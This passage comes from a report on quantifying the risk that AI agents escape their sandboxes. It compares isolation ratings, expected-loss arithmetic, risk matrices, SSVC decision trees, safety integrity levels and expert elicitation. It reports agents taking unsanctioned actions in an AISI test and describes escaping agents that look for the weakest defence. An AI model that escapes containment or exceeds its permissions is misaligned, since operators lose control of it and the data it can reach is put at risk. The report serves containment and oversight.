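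Some minimum requirements don't need a rating. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI committed to making before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) tells operators to test their emergency shutdown. A team can trigger the shutdown and see whether the agent stops, which is more informative than a score for the procedure.

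Rank order can also settle a choice between two products when one is at least as good as the other on every protection. Microsandbox did at least as well as arrakis on all four measures from Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison. A team that cares only about those measures, and can get both products on equal terms, can choose microsandbox without weighing one measure against another.

Some guidance similarly tries to avoid trade-offs with usefulness. Information Security Buzz reports that the NCSC wants companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every agent, since not running one is nearly always easier to reverse than running one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, does suggest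 that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them. For more valuable work, most organisations will accept some risk and must decide how much.

### Why expected loss needs probabilities

Suppose a company runs two agents for a year. Deployment A has an isolation rating of 3 and guards $10 million. Deployment B has a rating of 2 and guards $1 million. If an escape would cost everything the environment guards, then

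expected loss = yearly chance of escape × amount guarded.

The ratings imply that an escape is less likely at level 3 than at level 2. Both columns below agree with that.

| | Level 2 means 2%, level 3 means 1% | Level 2 means 2%, level 3 means 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from A | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from B | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Larger expected loss | A | B |

The ratings and the amounts at stake are the same in both columns, so they can't determine which deployment has the larger expected loss. A's is larger exactly when the chance of escape at level 3 is more than a tenth of the chance at level 2. More careful scoring wouldn't help, because a ranking doesn't give that ratio.

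The same gap affects budgets. Raising B from level 2 to level 3 would save $10,000 a year under the first set of chances and $19,900 under the second, so an upgrade that costs $15,000 a year is worthwhile only in the second case. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss might reasonably spend more on A than the expected loss alone would justify, but it would still want to know whether the chance of that loss is 1% or 0.01%.

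A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose internet access would let an agent do another $30,000 of useful work a year, and a serious incident would cost $10 million. On average, access is worth it if it raises the yearly chance of an incident by less than 0.3 percentage points. A team that is confident the increase is well below 0.1 points, or well above 1 point, doesn't need a more precise estimate.

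Multiplying an average chance by an average loss can also give a badly wrong estimate of expected loss. Suppose one agent in ten has a 10% chance of escaping and would do $10 million of damage if it did. The other nine can't escape, but would each do $1 million of damage if they did. The average chance of escape is 1% and the average damage is $1.9 million, which gives an expected loss of $19,000 per agent. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 million = $100,000, because the agents that can escape would also do the most damage.

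Adversaries who plan make such calculations harder. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods for estimating failures in engineered systems don't generally suit terrorism, because terrorists gather information and research options before they act. An agent trying to escape might likewise look for the weakest defence. Its chance of success would then depend partly on what it learns about the defences, so an estimate made before they change may not hold afterwards.

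### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid estimating probabilities by using a *risk matrix*, a table with categories of likelihood on one axis and categories of harm on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour from green to red. Some versions number the categories and multiply the two numbers. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices*, published in 2026, still describes matrices as among the most widely used tools for assessing risk. An isolation rating fits on the likelihood axis, so operators may well be tempted to use it there.

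*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard critique. Cox found that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices, but little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

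A two-by-two matrix shows why so few comparisons are certain. Suppose likelihood and harm vary independently and evenly from zero to some maximum, and each axis is split at the midpoint. The matrix guarantees which of two risks has the larger expected loss only when one is high on both axes and the other is low on both, which happens for one pair in eight (2 × ¼ × ¼). A risk with high likelihood and low harm could have a larger or smaller expected loss than a risk in any other cell.

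Risk matrices do worst when the likelier risks tend to be the less harmful ones. Cox proved that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. In this invented example, the matrix splits likelihood at 5% a year and harm at $5 million. It rates a deployment "low" if both values are below their splits and "medium" if only one is above.

| Deployment | Yearly chance of escape | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
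|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.5% | $4 million | Low | $140,000 |
| D | 4.5% | $3 million | Low | $135,000 |
| E | 7% | $500,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| F | 1% | $6.5 million | Medium | $65,000 |

Both "medium" deployments have smaller expected losses than both "low" ones. Somebody who used the matrix to choose between a "low" and a "medium" deployment would therefore always choose the larger risk, while somebody who tossed a coin would do so half the time.

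Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proofs, points out that his general results on ranking errors assume independent, evenly spread risks, so the error rate in practice depends on which risks an organisation faces. In agent environments, the probability and size of a loss are probably negatively correlated, which is the pattern risk matrices handle worst. Operators have good reason to put their most valuable data in their strongest sandboxes, which makes large losses less likely than small ones.

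Six years after Cox's paper, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little sign that public-health researchers had taken up his worse-than-random result, even when they cited Cox for other reasons. Some matrices also fail simpler checks. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review that found inconsistent colours in most matrices in oil and gas papers, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

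Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about security risk management, defends matrices. He accepts that they have many limitations but finds them effective for getting quick results in a facilitated workshop and for presenting complicated data at a glance. In his reply to Cox, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would reduce disagreement about which cell a risk belongs in, but they wouldn't fix the problem with the matrix in the example above, whose categories already have exact boundaries.

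*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a methods review for the European Food Safety Authority, says that risk matrices give an assessment structure, which should make it more consistent and easier for others to follow. It also cites research in which different people evaluated risks on matrices very differently, and recommends defining each output level clearly, preferably with numbers. *The Risk Matrix*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how people understand risk, reports that a redesigned matrix with larger cells for larger risks helped members of the public compare risks, although they still answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly.

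The defence is fairly convincing when the matrix is used to aid discussion. A team that argues about where to place its coding agent on the matrix may discover that nobody knows which credentials the agent holds. Using the finished matrix to allocate money is a problem. Wolters Kluwer recommends spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on working out how accidents could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable.

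### SSVC: decision trees instead of scores

Several of the CVSS critics at Carnegie Mellon later designed an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The university's Software Engineering Institute and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, created it in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*. SSVC replaces the severity score with a *decision tree*, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action.

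An assessor using CISA's decision tree answers four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much it would affect essential services and public well-being. The questions have three, two, two and three possible answers, which makes 36 paths to four outcomes. These range from tracking the flaw and fixing it on the normal schedule to acting as soon as possible. The assessor never adds or multiplies anything. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* describes levels of harm in words, such as "Multiple fatalities likely", so the assessor picks a description instead of assigning points.

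Software makers can use one decision tree to decide when to write a fix, and companies that use the software can use another to decide when to install it. The outcomes also have fairly clear meanings, whereas a CVSS score of 4.2 doesn't specify when to act. In CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, "defer" means not acting at present, and many organisations would still fix a deferred flaw within about 90 days.

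A decision tree for agent environments could branch on three factors: whether the agent is capable of attacking its environment, how much of the internet it can reach (none, a few approved sites or all of it), and how bad the worst plausible harm is (minor, serious or severe). That gives 18 paths. For a capable agent with open internet access and severe potential harm, the outcome might be "do not run". The same agent might be allowed to work on a disconnected machine under live monitoring. A manager could read all 18 paths in a few minutes and object to any of them, which is much harder with a weighted total.

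A decision tree like SSVC is still a lookup table of categories, much like a risk matrix with more axes. It can put very different risks on the same path. It avoids arithmetic, but the people who design it still have to decide, without probabilities, whether deployment A or deployment B needs attention first. SSVC's main advantage is that people can argue about a recommended action and check it later, and the Software Engineering Institute describes it as "testable". A company could, for instance, count how many of the flaws it deferred were exploited before it fixed them. For agent environments, the equivalent would be counting incidents in deployments approved using the tree.

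### Levels that stand for failure rates

Safety engineers use numbered levels tied to probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For a function that rarely has to act, each level is a range for the average probability that it fails when needed. The last column uses the rule for clean test results to give the number of independent tries without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that this probability is no higher than the top of the range.

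| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Clean tries to support the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

An engineer can work backwards from an acceptable risk to the level required. Suppose the pressure gets too high once in ten years, and the company will accept at most one explosion in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed (0.05%), which requires SIL 3. For functions that act continuously or often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead, so a level always comes with a statement of how people use the equipment.

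Even coarse, tenfold ranges like these would let the company make some comparisons of expected loss that the original ratings couldn't support. Suppose level 2 means a 1% to 10% yearly chance of escape, level 3 means 0.1% to 1%, and level 4 means 0.01% to 0.1%. Deployment A, at level 3 with $10 million at stake, has an expected yearly loss between $10,000 and $100,000. Deployment B, at level 2 with $1 million at stake, has the same range, so the company still can't rank them. If it moves A to level 4, A's range falls to between $1,000 and $10,000, so A's expected loss can't exceed B's.

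Safety integrity levels (SILs) are weaker evidence for software than the table suggests. Engineers can often calculate hardware failure rates from records of the parts. Software fails because of design mistakes, which don't appear at a steady rate the way worn-out parts do. IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on prescribed development methods for software, which get stricter at higher levels. A SIL 4 label on a program partly certifies how it was developed. Isolation software would have the same problem and would also face an adversary.

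To assign each isolation level its own escape rate, testers would need enough attempts of one precisely defined kind to support the range they claim. They would also need to sample configurations that operators use in practice, because a carefully prepared test environment may lack the mistakes that agents exploit. If 1% of real environments have a weakness that lets an agent out half the time, and the rest hold in 99.9% of attempts, the average chance of escape is about 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.6%, and most of that comes from the badly configured 1%.

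The operator also has to convert a rate per attempt into a rate per year. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping each time it tries, and agents make 1,000 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The operator therefore needs records of how often agents try, including failed attempts. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats monitoring and collecting evidence as parts of a sandbox, alongside isolation. That broader definition would help here, since an environment without reliable logs can't provide data for a failure rate.

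AISI's July incident suggests what such records could provide. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent and similar, the underlying rate would probably be between 4% and 15%. They were neither, so the 8% mainly describes that mix of models and settings. It is still more useful for planning than a rating of the virtual machines, because it measures how often harmful behaviour occurred when there was an opportunity for it. Many more organisations would have to publish their incident and run counts, including for periods without incidents, before anyone could estimate a rate for each isolation level. They would also have to repeat the work for new models.

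### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

Until such data exist, operators can use *expert elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting probabilities from specialists. The interviewer defines an event precisely, for example that a specified agent with a $500 budget escapes from a specified configuration, and asks each expert how many times it would happen in 1,000 attempts. The experts answer with a number because one engineer may use "unlikely" to mean 10% and another to mean 0.1%.

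People tend to be overconfident when they give ranges. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran in 1969, Harvard students gave ranges meant to contain the right answer 98% of the time, but about 43% of the answers fell outside them. Training reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Weather forecasters do far better. When good forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains roughly 70% of the time. But they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right, while engineers who judge sandboxes rarely get that kind of feedback.

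The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that checks experts before relying on them. Along with the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the interviewer knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 test questions should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about 9 times, between the middle and high values about 9 times, and above the high value about once.

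Suppose an expert instead gets 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke's score compares the observed shares, s, with the expected shares, p:

2 × 20 × [sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)] = 12.4

A well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large only about 0.6% of the time, so the method would give this expert little or no weight. Among experts who pass, it gives more weight to those with narrower ranges, because a range of 0% to 100% always contains the true value but is useless.

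Escape tests could be used to check how well experts predict escapes. Before testers publish their results, experts could predict how many times in 100 a particular agent will get out of each environment. Those who predict well deserve more trust on similar questions. It is less clear that they deserve more trust on undiscovered flaws, because test environments usually contain known weaknesses. Agreement among experts does not guarantee accuracy. The specialists who rated the difficulty of tasks in SandboxEscapeBench agreed closely, but their ratings did not match the agents' results.

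How an operator combines expert estimates can matter as much as which experts it asks. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of escape at 0.1% and one puts it at 5%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is 0.59%. If an escape would cost $10 million, the expected yearly loss is $10,000 using the median and $59,000 using the mean. The operator should find out what the tenth expert knows before choosing between them.

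### Numerical limits in AI risk management

Some industries set numerical limits on the probability of disaster. The US nuclear regulator uses a goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours.

The numerical limits in AI rules mostly apply to things other than containment. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is on a ratio scale, but it measures training computation, which is only indirectly linked to harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable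 and material" but sets no probability. The NCSC tells organisations to set their own limit on acceptable risk before they choose controls for an agent.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define acceptable levels of risk, use them to help set limits on model capabilities, and base decisions mainly on those limits, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The same approach could work for containment. A company could use a rough probability to decide which agents need a disconnected machine, then enforce that decision as a minimum requirement.

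A limit set directly on the probability of escape can require a great deal of testing. Suppose a company accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of an escape each year from an environment that handles 50 runs a day. That is 18,250 runs a year, so the chance of escape per run must stay below about 1 in 18 million. Supporting this by testing ordinary runs would take about 55 million runs without an escape. If reliable logs showed that agents try to escape in only one run in 1,000, the limit per attempt would be about 1 in 18,000, and testers who told the agent to escape would need about 55,000 attempts without an escape. Logging attempts could therefore cut the testing a thousandfold, provided the logs record nearly all of them.
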